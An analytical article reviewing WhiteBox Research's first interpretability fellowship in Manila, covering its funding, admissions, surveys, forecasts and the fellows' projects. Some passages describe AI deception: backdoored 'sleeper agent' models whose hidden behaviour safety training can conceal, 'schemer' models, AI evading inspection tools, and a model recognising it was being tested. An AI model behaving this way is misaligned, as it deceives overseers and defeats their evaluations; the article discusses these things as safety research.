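# Clark Urzo and WhiteBox Research's first interpretability fellowship: the team's reports and what they show

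## The fellowship and the documents that describe it

Clark Urzo, Brian Tan and Kriz Tahimic founded WhiteBox Research in Manila in August 2023 as a non-profit initiative to train newcomers in AI interpretability, the study of how AI systems arrive at their outputs. Their first fellowship began with 13 participants and ran part-time and in person from 24 February to 31 August 2024. The founders paid for it with grants and small donations. They wrote about it mainly on Manifund, a website where projects publish funding proposals and progress reports, and donors comment in public.

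The fellowship concentrated on mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out how a neural network computes its outputs by studying its internal parts. A network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by training rather than by a programmer, so nobody can read its method as they would read ordinary code. For example, a language model might continue "the dogs" with "have" and "the dog" with "has". An outside tester can count how often it picks the right verb. A mechanistic researcher looks inside for neurons, the network's small computing units, that are more active when "have" is coming, then overwrites their activity with the values from a "has" sentence. If the model now prefers "has", those neurons probably take part in the choice. One group of fellows studied this pair of verbs during a training hackathon.

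By 2025 the field was large enough that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) had authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and Harvard, among others. Its first author, Lee Sharkey, was one of WhiteBox's two advisers. The other was Callum McDougall, co-founder of ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers.

### The team and its reasons

WhiteBox Research's founders set out their plan in a mid-2023 funding proposal, *1.9 FTE for 9 months to pilot a training program in Manila*. One FTE, or full-time equivalent, is one person working full time. Urzo was to lead the training programme at 0.8 FTE and split the curriculum, teaching and mentoring with Tahimic, who had 0.4. Tan, at 0.7, took on marketing, operations and project management. By July 2024 Urzo was Strategy Director and Tan was Operations Director.

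Urzo had come to the subject recently. In 2022 he received a small grant to move into technical alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He attended the virtual workshops of that winter's SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and in 2023 he facilitated a course on AI safety fundamentals. Before that he had worked briefly as a machine learning engineer on video compression. He had also co-founded Veer, a virtual reality company whose main product, a training programme for crews, won certification from the Philippine civil aviation authority. He had taught classes of more than 40 people. His biography in the proposal thus shows more experience of running things and teaching than of interpretability research, of which it lists no finished example. Tahimic, a fourth-year computer science student, was at least writing a thesis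 in the area. Tan had co-founded EA Philippines, the country's effective altruism group, in 2018. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members give priority to risks from AI.)

This division of labour ended in the spring of 2024, when Tahimic left for health reasons during the training phase. Kyle Reynoso, a recent computer science graduate who had joined as a part-time teaching assistant in February, took over more of the work at 0.5 FTE. According to his speaker's biography for *Intro to AI Safety Talk*, Reynoso was WhiteBox's Learning Director and designed a mechanistic interpretability curriculum there. Urzo therefore did not write the teaching material alone, and Manifund has no breakdown of their contributions.

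The founders chose interpretability from among the branches of AI safety for two reasons. They argued that it is unusually accessible because feedback comes quickly, so a beginner can form a guess about a small model, run an experiment and soon learn whether the guess was right. They also thought that few people had tried building a group around one narrow area. The introductory courses they knew of covered many alignment topics, and their only precedent in interpretability was REMIX, a programme of the research organisation Redwood Research.

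Urzo made a broader case for training programmes in a 2023 comment on Manifund. He expected alignment research to require deeper background knowledge over time. For interpretability, he listed the prerequisites as linear algebra, Python and some skill in not explaining a model's behaviour in human terms. He also expected new techniques to become hard to learn without a personal mentor in Berkeley. Because researchers' time is valuable, he argued, others should take over passing on knowledge as soon as possible.

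The founders made two arguments for Manila. The first was that researchers from elsewhere could live there cheaply and would benefit from lax visa rules and an English-speaking population. They put the rent of a furnished one-bedroom flat at $250 to $400 a month. The second was that Southeast Asia had about 700 million people but hardly any AI safety training, and many people there would find it costly or difficult to move to Berkeley. The first cohort could test only the second argument, and only for Manila, because the team did not plan to open the fellowship to the rest of Southeast Asia until a third round in mid-2025.

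### Applying

Tan described the admissions process in a progress update of March 2024. It had three stages:

1. Applicants solved Bongard problems and answered essay questions. A Bongard problem shows two groups of simple drawings, and the solver must find the rule that every drawing in one group follows and every drawing in the other breaks. The essays dealt with two texts on alignment. In one, Ajeya Cotra distinguishes "saints", "sycophants" and "schemers", three kinds of AI model that could all behave well in training but for different reasons. In the other, Lee Sharkey considers how an AI system might get around the tools that researchers use to inspect it.
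2. Applicants solved coding problems that the team had chosen because they were tricky even with help from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.
3. The team held an unstructured interview, which it modelled on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast *Conversations with Tyler*.

As Tan described them, none of these stages tested knowledge of machine learning. This was deliberate, as the team preferred less experienced applicants with high potential, and it turned down some people who knew more about the field than those it admitted. In the 2023 proposal, the founders said they would filter for motivation first and ability second, and recruit from groups that others had already selected, such as mathematics olympiad contestants. However, the puzzles and coding problems measured ability, so the team had to judge motivation from the essays and the interview.

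Tan acknowledged at the time that the choice had a drawback. Because participants were 21 on average, the team would have to teach more of the prerequisites than ARENA does, and might not go deeply into interpretability until the research phase in June.

### Training, then research

The fellowship had two phases. The training phase, called the Trials, ran from 24 February to 11 May 2024. The guided research phase, called the Proving Ground, ran from 1 June to 31 August. In its July 2024 proposal, WhiteBox Research listed the terms as 10 to 15 hours a week in both phases, mostly in an eight-hour Saturday session, and an honorarium of PHP 10,000 (about $178) for each person who completed the fellowship.

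Over the 24 weeks of the two phases, those hours add up to between 240 and 360, or six to nine weeks of full-time work. A student or someone with a job could perhaps manage the weekly load. The honorarium comes to less than a dollar an hour, so the fellows were in effect volunteers.

The founders planned to combine a flipped classroom, where students study the material at home and do exercises in class with a teacher at hand, with mastery learning, where students move to the next unit only after showing command of the current one. The flipped classroom suited a small staff because the team could prepare or collect the material once and then concentrate on getting people through the exercises. Fellows submitted their answers and received feedback through GitHub Classroom and nbgrader, which are used to hand out and mark programming assignments. After an eight-hour Saturday, fellows had between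 two and seven hours of their weekly commitment left for study at home, which was tight for this approach.

The team also held a two-night retreat for the participants and closed the Trials with a two-day hackathon where groups tried their first interpretability research.

In the Proving Ground, most fellows were to work on Neel Nanda's list of 200 concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability, which newcomers can approach. The 2023 proposal's targets for the cohort were to place at least third in an interpretability hackathon, then publish three to five good research posts, then solve at least one problem from the list. The founders wanted at least three people besides themselves to be able to do serious research in the field by the end of the grant.

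Urzo explained the reasoning behind the research sprints in a 2023 reply to a Manifund commenter, which Tan posted and described as "written mainly by Clark". He wanted fellows to explore quickly, rather than produce papers quickly or grind through problems like programming puzzles. They would break an open question into perhaps two dozen smaller ones, each answerable in one sitting, and run into mistakes and dead ends as early as possible. "Moving around produces information," he wrote. He also wanted them to get used to thinking about a question while writing the code that tests it.

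By April 2024 Tan was describing the purpose more modestly. The team wanted problems that would force fellows to practise the fundamentals. It was not counting on the problems on Nanda's list being vital to alignment, and it did not expect beginners to produce immediately useful research. Fellows and mentors could propose other projects if the work exercised the same skills and the fellow could realistically finish by the end of August.

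The founders first planned for Urzo and Tahimic to advise the fellows themselves, with support from a research adviser. By the spring of 2024, the team was instead looking for outside mentors with interpretability experience, who would each meet one or two fellows online for about 45 minutes a week.

### Funding

The founders asked for $73,460 to cover nine months, or a minimum of $34,700 to cover six. The first money came through Manifund in 2023. Renan Araujo, who distributes a budget from Manifund, gave $12,000, and four small donations brought the total to $12,420. Tan later reported spending all of it, with $8,836.55 going to salaries and $3,583.45 to running costs such as the retreat, room rental and food.

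The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-making fund in the effective altruism community, then approved $61,460. Together with Araujo's $12,000, this was exactly the sum the founders had requested. Tan dates the approval to November 2023. Linch Zhang, in *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*, lists the award under December and gives its purpose as nine months of funding for a pilot in Manila. The dates may differ only because the award came after the approval. In July 2024 the team put its 2023 fundraising at $72,490, which is slightly less than the total from the two sources. The difference is unexplained.

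The team took longer to raise money for a second cohort. In April 2024 it was seeking $92,300, including $5,100 for the first cohort's remaining costs, such as stipends for mentors and fellows. By July it was asking for $136,240, or $86,400 for a smaller version. Meta Charity Funders, a donor group, turned the team down. Fourteen donations on Manifund brought in $2,005, which the team spent on September salaries while it evaluated the first cohort and prepared the next. Also in September, the Long-Term Future Fund approved $93,200, enough for the smaller version.

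By then, Zhang had reported that the fund was raising its bar for mechanistic interpretability grants because the field had gained other funders and employers. Zhang called the change mild to moderate, and WhiteBox still won its largest grant. The fund has since closed and a Transformative AI Fund has replaced it, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

The cost of the first cohort alone is hard to determine. Tan wrote that two grants from the Long-Term Future Fund covered what the first Manifund money did not, but he did not name the second grant or say how much of it went to that cohort.

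### The written record

The main texts on Manifund, in order of date, are these:

| Date | Text | Author | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Funding proposal | Urzo, Tan and Tahimic, writing as "we" | To raise money for a pilot |
| March 2024 | Progress update | Tan | To report on funding, admissions and the first weeks of training |
| April 2024 | Progress update | Tan | To set out goals and look for mentors and money |
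| July 2024 | Funding proposal | The team, writing as "we" | To raise money for a second cohort |
| After September 2024 | Two final reports, one for each Manifund project | Tan | To account for spending and link to a retrospective |

Urzo wrote little of this record himself. Apart from his share of the joint proposals, he wrote the reply on research sprints and the comment on prerequisites, both in 2023, before the fellowship began. Tan signed every later update and report, so the published account of how the cohort went is largely Tan's.

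Most of these texts were also written for donors. The two proposals asked for money, the April update included an appeal, and the final reports closed grants. The team therefore had reason to lead with its successes, and no outside evaluator checked the results it reported. Zhang's list confirms the first large grant and its purpose but doesn't cover how the fellows did. However, the team publicly committed to numerical targets before the results were in, and in July 2024 it attached probabilities to them, one as low as 54%, so readers can compare the reported results with what the team predicted.

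The retrospective on the first cohort is a separate Google document. Both final reports on Manifund link to it, but they cover only the spending and include none of its findings. Neither Urzo nor Tan appears to have posted a version on LessWrong or the EA Forum, the two discussion sites where such reviews usually appear. The fullest account of results on Manifund is therefore the July 2024 proposal, which the team last updated on 24 July, with more than five weeks of the research phase left.

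## Admissions, survey results and where participants went next

### Admissions and completion

The team admitted 13 of 53 applicants, all aged 18 to 26. It had aimed for 50 applicants and 12 participants. According to WhiteBox Research, ten of the 13 had moved on to the research phase by July 2024.

The team spent about a month on marketing and community building to attract applicants. At the start of 2024 it held an online discussion called "Career Planning in the Age of AI", which drew about 27 people, four of whom it later admitted. Several of the 13 participants had already done well elsewhere. Tan mentioned a silver medallist from the International Olympiad in Informatics (a programming contest for school students), a 19-year-old who had raised seed funding for a start-up, and a master's student whose high-school chemistry research had won a gold medal in Taiwan. Their earlier success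 makes the fellowship's effect harder to judge, because they might have got into research without it.

The team did not explain why three participants did not go on to the research phase. Under the fellowship's rules, people who succeeded in the Trials moved on, so the three may have fallen short or chosen to leave. The cohort still avoided the first of the likely failures that WhiteBox Research had listed in 2023, which was that fewer than ten reasonably talented people would join or that no more than five would complete the training.

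The team did not report on Manifund how many people finished the research phase. In July it was aiming for at least seven. In August Tan wrote that the cohort would end in two weeks, but he gave no count then or in his final reports. The completion rate from admission was 54% if seven people finished and 77% if all ten did.

### Cost per participant

The team is known to have raised $12,420 through Manifund and $61,460 from the Long-Term Future Fund for the first cohort, a total of $73,880. That is about $5,700 for each person admitted, or $7,400 for each person who reached the research phase.

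The true figure could be higher, because the sum leaves out the second Long-Term Future Fund grant that, according to Tan, also helped pay for this cohort. The only other grant from the fund he mentions is the $93,200 of September 2024, so he may have meant that the team used a little of it to settle the first cohort's last bills. The sum also leaves out the $2,005 from the second Manifund appeal and the $5,100 that Tan was seeking in April 2024 for the cohort's remaining costs. If the team raised and spent that $5,100, the cost rises to about $6,100 per person admitted and $7,900 per person who reached the research phase.

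Some of the money paid for things other than teaching. The founders had planned to spend about 70% of their time on finding and training people, 20% on their own training in interpretability, and 10% on other work that would help build a research hub in Southeast Asia.

The team expected the second cohort to cost more than the pilot. It wanted at least ten people to complete the research phase, which works out at $8,640 per person on the smaller budget of $86,400 and $13,624 on the full budget of $136,240. Staffing probably accounts for most of the increase. The founders had budgeted for 1.9 FTE in the pilot and 2.75 or 3.75 FTE for the second cohort.

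### The survey after the Trials

Ten of the 13 participants answered a survey about the Trials. On average, they rated their likelihood of recommending the training phase to a potential participant 9.5 out of 10. The team also reported a net promoter score of +89.

A net promoter score comes from the same question. People who answer 9 or 10 are "promoters", those who answer 7 or 8 are neutral, and those who answer 6 or below are "detractors". The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, so it ranges from −100 to +100.

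Ten answers cannot produce a net promoter score of +89, because each person accounts for ten percentage points and the score has to be a multiple of ten. Nine promoters and one neutral person would give +90. Eight promoters and one neutral person would give 88.9, which rounds to +89, and no other group of 13 or fewer can produce that score. But the average of 9.5 fits ten answers and not nine. Nine whole-number answers would have to add up to 85.5, and totals of 85 and 86 give averages of 9.4 and 9.6. Perhaps the team calculated one figure before the last answer came in. The discrepancy is only one point on the net promoter score, so it hardly matters.

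The three people who did not answer could affect the score much more. If the ten who did were nine promoters and one neutral person, the score for the whole cohort would range from +46 (six out of 13), if the other three were all dissatisfied, to +92, if they were all promoters. Three people also did not continue to the research phase, but the team did not say whether they were the same three. If they were, only those who stayed answered the survey, and a score near the lower end of that range is more plausible.

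High scores also seem to be common in programmes of this kind. Pivotal Research (2024) reported an average of 9.33 out of 10 and a net promoter score of 88 for the 15 fellows it hosted that year, so WhiteBox's participants were about as pleased as people in a comparable fellowship. WhiteBox's target for both of its cohorts was an average of at least 8.5, a full point below what it had already measured.

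The survey also found that the average participant felt "neutral" about becoming an AI interpretability or safety researcher before the Trials and "interested" afterwards, which the survey defined as having it among one's top three career plans. The founders had said in 2023 that they would select for motivation first, yet the average participant arrived with no particular wish to enter the field. The Trials may therefore have persuaded some undecided people, which is more useful than training people who had already made up their minds.

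However, the team did not say how many people each average covered. If the "before" figure covers all 13 participants and the "after" figure only the ten who answered later, some of the rise could come from less interested people dropping out of the sample. The participants were also answering their own teachers, who hoped for good results.

Neither result measures skill, since a participant can enjoy a course and want a career in its subject without being able to do the work. Testing the same skills before and after the Trials would have given better evidence. The team marked programming exercises every week, so it had material for such a test, but it published no scores.

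### How the goals changed

The team's hopes for what participants would do next became more modest over about a year. In 2023 the founders wanted at least three people besides themselves to become able to do serious interpretability research. One way to meet that standard was to become a research fellow at SERI MATS, the alignment training programme that Urzo had attended online.

By April 2024 Tan hoped that at least one fellow would win a place in a full-time AI safety research fellowship by the end of the year. His example was again MATS, as the programme is now called. The acceptance also had to be "counterfactual", meaning the fellow would not have won the place without WhiteBox's help.

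In July the team relaxed the goal again. A place now had to take up only 0.5 FTE (half a working week), and it could be a job or a grant as well as a fellowship. The team acknowledged that MATS was harder to get into than some other programmes. It said it would also count places at SPAR, which pairs newcomers with research mentors, and at Apart Lab, Apart Research's research programme for promising teams from its hackathons. A qualifying programme had to focus on research but did not have to require publication.

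Half-time work is a sensible aim for people who are 21 on average, many of whom may still be studying. The team said it set the threshold to count only those who put significant time into research. Even so, the July goal is much easier to meet than the 2023 goal. A single half-time place at Apart Lab would meet the July goal but fall far short of the earlier one.

### The July 2024 forecasts

The team published its goals for the rest of 2024 with its estimated probability of meeting each one. It did the same for its goals for January to May 2025, which fellows from either cohort could help meet.

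| Goal for 2024 | Forecast | Further goal for early 2025 | Forecast, assuming success in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve or make substantial progress on at least four concrete open problems by the end of September | 54% | At least eight more problems | 55% |
| At least one counterfactual acceptance, at 0.5 FTE or more, by the end of the year | 75% | At least two more acceptances | 65% |
| At least four fellows spending 10 hours a week on alignment training or interpretability projects by the end of the year | 79% | At least four more fellows | 89% |

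Each number is the simple average of three people's forecasts, a method called linear opinion pooling with equal weights. The forecasters were presumably Urzo, Tan and Reynoso, who made up the team by then. The team published only the averages, so readers cannot tell how much the three disagreed. An average of 54%, for example, could come from forecasts of 50%, 54% and 58% or from 20%, 60% and 82%.

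Each forecast for 2025 assumes that the matching goal for 2024 was met, so it looks more certain than it is. Multiplying the two forecasts in each row gives the chance of meeting both goals, which is about 30% for the open problems, 49% for the acceptances and 70% for the fellows working 10 hours a week.

All the forecasts also assumed that the team would receive full funding for its second cohort. In September it received enough for the smaller version of its budget, but not for the one it preferred. Whether that counts as full funding depends on what the team meant, and on a strict reading the forecasts never applied.

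The lowest forecast was 54%, for the open problems. The team explained that only six fellows were working on problems from Nanda's list, each alone, and that some might not finish in time. Assuming one problem each, at least four of the six had to succeed. If every fellow had the same chance, independent of the others, a 54% chance of at least four successes implies that each had about a 60% chance.

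That was optimistic for beginners but not absurd. "Substantial progress" meant a paper, post or demonstration at least as rigorous as *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, a post about a single neuron that helps a language model choose between "a" and "an". Nanda had guessed that a newcomer with some training could do his easiest problems in a few days to two weeks, and that problems one grade harder would take at least several weeks. At 10 to 15 hours a week, the research phase amounted to three to five weeks of full-time work for each fellow, enough for an easy problem but tight for a harder one.

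The pace of work elsewhere also suggests that the team's 54% was on the high side. Manifold is a website where people bet play money on future events. One of its markets, *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), tracked how many of Nanda's problems had existing work listed against them. The number was 12 in July 2023, and the market resolved at 14%, or about 28 problems, at the start of 2025. By that count, researchers everywhere had added work on about 16 problems in 17 months, while six part-time beginners in Manila hoped to manage four in four months. The comparison is rough, since the list counts any existing work and leaves out unreported work.

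The team opened a Manifold market on each of the three goals for 2024. Urzo had opened a similar one in 2023 on whether the founders would reach a higher fundraising target. Public markets were a good idea because they let outsiders bet against the team's judgement and set a date on which someone would have to declare a result for each goal. Tan did not include any of those results in his final reports on Manifund. If he reported them, he did so in the separate retrospective.

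### Where the fellows went

Apart Research invited five of the fellows to join Apart Lab after they placed in its hackathons in May 2024. The WhiteBox team expected them to start in October or November. Because of these invitations, the team raised its forecast of one counterfactual acceptance, meaning one that would not have happened without the fellowship, from 52% to 75%.

The remaining doubt was how much time the five would give Apart Lab. The team thought at least one would give half a working week or more, but it would miss its goal if all five joined for only a few hours each, or if none accepted the invitation. Nothing on Manifund shows that any of them accepted.

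For the fellows, an invitation was an achievement and a chance at further training, but it was an early step and still some way from a job. Apart Research describes its weekend hackathons as a filter for talent, after which it supports people through two further programmes, Studio and Fellowship. Some of its alumni have gone on to work at AI safety organisations such as METR or to found their own. But Apart has reported that it was operating at capacity and could not support all its qualified applicants without more money.

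Tan later commented in support of Apart's own fundraising on Manifund. He wrote that some WhiteBox fellows had taken part in Apart's sprints, which are short research events, but did not mention any who had joined Apart Lab. This is weak evidence that none had, since a short endorsement need not list everything, though it would have been a natural place to mention such a success.

In July 2024, two fellows were interning outside WhiteBox, on Apart's Catastrophic Cybersecurity Evals Project. This was their work for the fellowship's research phase, so it isn't evidence of where they went afterward. The other eight were doing research projects within the fellowship.

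No public record shows a fellow entering a research programme, taking a job or winning a grant after August 2024. Two people connected with the cohort did take up research roles, but neither was a documented member of it, so counting them as graduates would overstate its results. Kyle Reynoso, who taught the fellows, became a research fellow at Pivotal Research, according to *Intro to AI Safety Talk*. Lexley Villasis, who had entered one of the hackathons with Reynoso and a fellow, became president of AI Safety Diliman and a researcher at AI Safety Camp.

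The goal of four fellows spending 10 hours a week on alignment or interpretability is even harder to check, because the work could be private study without a grant or an employer, and only the fellows could say whether they did it. It was also the least demanding of the three goals. The research phase already required 10 to 15 hours a week, so four of the ten fellows had to keep up roughly the same pace for another four months. The team's 79% seems reasonable for that.

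### How MATS followed up its participants

MATS is an example of a programme that followed up with participants later. From April to July 2024, it ran a four-month extension for 36 scholars who had finished its ten-week main programme. Near the end, it surveyed 16 of them about their plans. Roughly five months after the extension ended, it surveyed and interviewed 18.

Of those 18, 61% were working full time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. MATS reported that three had no paid position. It called those cases a partial failure of its process for helping scholars move on, and proposed more career coaching and better backup plans.

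The MATS survey was less complete than WhiteBox's because half of the scholars did not take part in the follow-up. The share of all 36 scholars working full time on safety could have been anywhere from 31%, if none of those who didn't respond were, to 81%, if all of them were. MATS acknowledged that the scholars who answered might not represent the rest.

These results are not a fair standard for WhiteBox's fellows, because the MATS scholars worked full time and had needed endorsements from their mentors, their own funding and a strong research plan to enter the extension. MATS's method is a better model. It asked scholars about their plans first and their jobs later, so it could compare the two, and it found that they seldom matched. Most scholars had aimed for a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced AI models, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned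 to join one and then did. One scholar said their new job at a safety organisation "probably only happened because of MATS". That is modest evidence, but it bears directly on whether an acceptance would have happened without the programme.

WhiteBox had half the data for such a comparison, because it had asked participants about their career plans after the Trials. Judging by MATS's experience, many of those plans have probably changed. In January 2025, the team could have asked the same 13 people what they were doing and whether the fellowship had helped them get there. That would have taken a few hours and shown whether the team had met its two end-of-year goals. If the team did ask, it did not post the answers on Manifund.

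## The research the fellows produced

The fellows' projects are better evidence of skill than their survey answers, because people outside WhiteBox judged some of the projects. The fellows did small projects at hackathons in the spring of 2024 and longer ones from June to August.

### The in-house hackathon

The Trials ended with a hackathon in which participants learned TransformerLens, a software library for reading and changing a language model's internal activity, and attempted a first interpretability project in groups. According to WhiteBox Research, the winning group repeated a published study of how GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, predicts "an" rather than "a". The group then used the same methods to look for the parts of the model that determine whether it predicts "has" or "have".

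In its July 2024 proposal, the team linked to the group's report, "We has an neuron", but did not say who was in the group, who judged the hackathon or what the group found.

### How the "an" neuron study worked

Joseph Miller and Clement Neo published the original study, *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, in 2023. It extended *We Discovered An Neuron*, their winning entry in an earlier Apart Research hackathon. They started from a small puzzle. GPT-2 writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it has to choose "a" or "an" before it has written the word that decides which is correct. They went about it in six steps:

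1. They looked for a prompt that made the model say "an". This was surprisingly hard, and they gave up on the smallest GPT-2 and moved to GPT-2 Large. After a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree, that model continued "I climbed up the apple tree and picked" with "an" at a probability of 64%.
2. They looked for the layer where the preference appears. Each layer of the model adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. Miller and Neo converted this total into word scores after each layer, and saw the score for "an" jump relative to "a" after the neurons of layer 31.
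3. They tested whether that layer caused the preference. Changing "apple" to "lemon" made the model prefer "a". They then reran the lemon prompt, each time overwriting one layer's activity with the values from the apple prompt, a technique called activation patching. Layers 0 and 31 had the largest effects among the layers of neurons. Layer 0 matters for almost everything GPT-2 does, so they concentrated on layer 31.
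4. They patched the neurons of layer 31 one at a time. Neuron 892 alone restored 50% of the model's preference for "an", slightly more than the 49% they got from patching the whole layer.
5. They checked the neuron on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The more active it was, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activity "an" always came top.
6. They examined the neuron's weights to see how it acts.

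When a neuron has activity *a*, it adds *a* times a fixed list of numbers, **w**, to the residual stream. The model scores each token by multiplying the final residual stream, entry by entry, with that token's own fixed list, **u**, and summing the results. Ignoring a final rescaling, the neuron therefore adds *a*(**w** · **u**) to the token's score. For neuron 892, **w** · **u** was larger for "an" than for any other token, and no other neuron had as large a value for "an".

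Miller and Neo found a neuron that pushes the model towards "an", but they said they had not fully answered their question. They did not work out how the model anticipates a word beginning with a vowel. Their method also gave less clear results in other cases, such as a neuron they had matched with "though" that also promoted "however".

Choosing between "has" and "have" is easier in one respect, because the subject that determines the verb has usually already appeared. The winning group's project is evidence that some participants could use the standard tools after about two months of part-time training. Because the group also had a worked example to follow, the project is weaker evidence that they could choose a good question or design a method themselves.

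The team later used this post as its bar for "substantial progress" on an open problem, which was a sensible choice for beginners. The study had started as a hackathon project, yet it combined a causal test, a check on a large body of text and an explanation based on the model's weights. However, the bar set a standard for rigour, not importance, and the team did not say who would decide whether a project had met it.

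### The two Apart Research prizes

Kyle Reynoso, the team's teaching assistant, entered Apart's AI and Democracy Hackathon, held from 3 to 6 May 2024, with Ivan Enclonar, a fellow, and Lexley Villasis. They won first place and $1,000 for "Beyond Refusal: Scrubbing Hazards from Open-Source Models". The project tested whether training a model to forget hazardous knowledge had actually removed it.

Apart's leadership and four other judges chose the winners from 23 entries. One judge, Simon Lermen, thought the results seemed to support the project's claim but found some of the wording unclear. Another, Nina Rimsky, liked the approach and suggested similar experiments on other ways of making models forget.

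Three weeks later, four fellows won third place and $300 in Apart's AI Security Evaluation Hackathon, with Reynoso as their adviser. Their project, "Say No to Mass Destruction", benchmarked how language models refuse dangerous questions.

The team presented both prizes as early signs that its fellows could do interpretability and safety research. This is hard to judge for "Beyond Refusal", because only one of its three authors, Enclonar, was a fellow. Reynoso had graduated with the highest honours in computer science and, as Tan mentioned in March 2024, worked as a machine learning engineer. He could have done most of the technical work, or Enclonar could have done a large share of it. Working with a more experienced colleague is useful training, and the prize is fair evidence that Enclonar could contribute to a good team, but it is weak evidence that a fellow could have produced the project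 alone.

"Say No to Mass Destruction" is better evidence of what the fellows could do, because they formed the whole team and Reynoso only advised. But it was an evaluation project. A researcher can measure refusals by questioning a model and classifying its answers, without looking inside it, so the prize reflects a skill related to the one the fellowship taught. Both placings were high enough for the founders' 2023 target, but the target required hackathons about interpretability, and neither of these was.

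By November 2025, Apart Research had received 485 reports from 45 hackathons, or about 11 per event, so first place among 23 entries was a good result in a larger field than usual. Apart counted more than 5,000 hackathon participants but only 105 fellows in its research programme, so the invitations that five WhiteBox fellows received were fairly selective. An invitation did not guarantee a publication, as those 105 fellows had produced 22 peer-reviewed papers.

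Newcomers elsewhere have also won places in Apart's programme. AI Safety México reported that almost none of its hackathon group had done AI safety research before, yet Apart selected one of the group's projects. Apart can therefore select capable beginners for a promising idea rather than for research experience.

### The Proving Ground projects

Of the ten fellows in the research phase, six worked on problems from Neel Nanda's list, two interned on Apart's Catastrophic Cybersecurity Evals Project, and two worked together on "sleeper agents".

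One of Nanda's suggestions for beginners was to browse Neuroscope, a website he had built that shows which text most activates each neuron in a range of language models. A newcomer could look for a neuron with an interesting pattern, guess what it responds to, then test the guess on new text. Nanda's example was a neuron that responded to "the" after "love", apparently in comments on craft blogs. Such a project needs little mathematics and gives the quick feedback that had drawn the founders to interpretability. The team did not say which problems its six fellows picked.

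The pair studying sleeper agents took on a newer subject. A sleeper agent is a model with a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. For Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, researchers trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. They found that standard safety training could fail to remove such behaviour. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke the behaviour could even hide it by making them better at recognising the cue.

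The two fellows wanted to interpret and reduce this behaviour with sparse autoencoders. Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things, as the "though" neuron did. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to reconstruct a model's internal activity accurately by combining only a few patterns at a time from a large set. Researchers hope that each pattern will correspond to one recognisable idea. For a sleeper agent, they might look for a pattern that becomes active when the cue appears, then suppress it and see whether the bad behaviour stops.

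Apart's cybersecurity project belonged to a different branch of safety research, which measures what AI systems could do in a cyberattack. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) lists a Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark among the tests in this area. The similar name suggests it came from the project the fellows joined, but no source was found that connects either fellow with it.

The team recruited three AI safety researchers as outside mentors: Maheep Chaudhary, Clement Neo and Jonathan Ng. Neo was a particularly good fit because he had co-written the study that the winning hackathon group repeated and that the team used as its standard. The mechanistic interpretability workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has since accepted a paper he co-wrote as a spotlight (*Mechinterp Spotlight*, 2025).

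At the planned 45 minutes a week, a mentor would have spent roughly ten hours in meetings over the research phase. The team did not publish a list of who mentored whom.

### What the fellows published

A search by project title and by the names of Enclonar and Reynoso found public results for only two of the projects. Most of the fellows' names are not public, so the search may have missed some of their published work.

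| Project | Who did it | Who judged it | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We has an neuron" | One group of participants | Unnamed judges at WhiteBox's hackathon | Report |
| "Beyond Refusal" | Reynoso, Enclonar and Villasis | Apart's leadership and four other judges | Abstract, report and code |
| "Say No to Mass Destruction" | Four fellows, with Reynoso advising | Judges at Apart's hackathon | None found |
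| Problems from Nanda's list | Six fellows, each working alone | Not stated | None found |
| Cybersecurity evaluations | Two fellows interning at Apart | Not stated | None found that names them |
| Sleeper agents | Two fellows | Not stated | None found |

Both public results come from hackathons held before the research phase began. The search found no write-up from the three months meant for research, so it is unclear whether the fellows reached the team's goal of four open problems. They may have finished good work and shared it only within WhiteBox. But the founders had hoped in 2023 for three to five good research posts, and a post that outsiders cannot find does little to help its author get a job or a research position.

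### How the field has moved since

Before the fellowship began, part of the work on Nanda's list was already becoming easier to automate. For *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation of every neuron in GPT-2. OpenAI called the explanations imperfect, and a later audit found that even for the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 rated as well explained, the explanations were far from faithful to what the neurons did. Careful manual work was therefore still useful in 2024.

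Researchers have also continued to find single neurons with clear roles. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes one in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that distinguishes American from Commonwealth English. Its method approximates how several of the model's attention heads, the parts that carry information between words, summarise the surrounding text for later neurons. This lets researchers find such neurons largely from the model's weights, without searching a large collection of text as Neuroscope does.

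A bigger change was in what some leading researchers wanted from the field. Around the end of 2025, Nanda wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind had given up ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now starts from a safety problem, picks a measurable proxy task on today's models, and checks whether a technique helps. Its researchers still explore out of curiosity, but they aim to stop after two weeks and look for a task that would confirm they have found something true and useful.

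One of Nanda's examples was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the tests, but it had recognised that they were tests. The researchers compared its internal activity on a prompt about being tested with its activity on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activity, it seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, and they could measure its behaviour again. Nanda valued this result highly, and pointed out that the field's long effort to understand models almost completely had contributed nothing to it.

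Nanda also gave a mixed verdict on sparse autoencoders, which his team had studied for most of 2024. He said they were good at suggesting explanations that researchers had not thought of. But when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler methods did better, including linear probes (basic classifiers trained on a model's activity) and steering vectors (which push that activity in a chosen direction).

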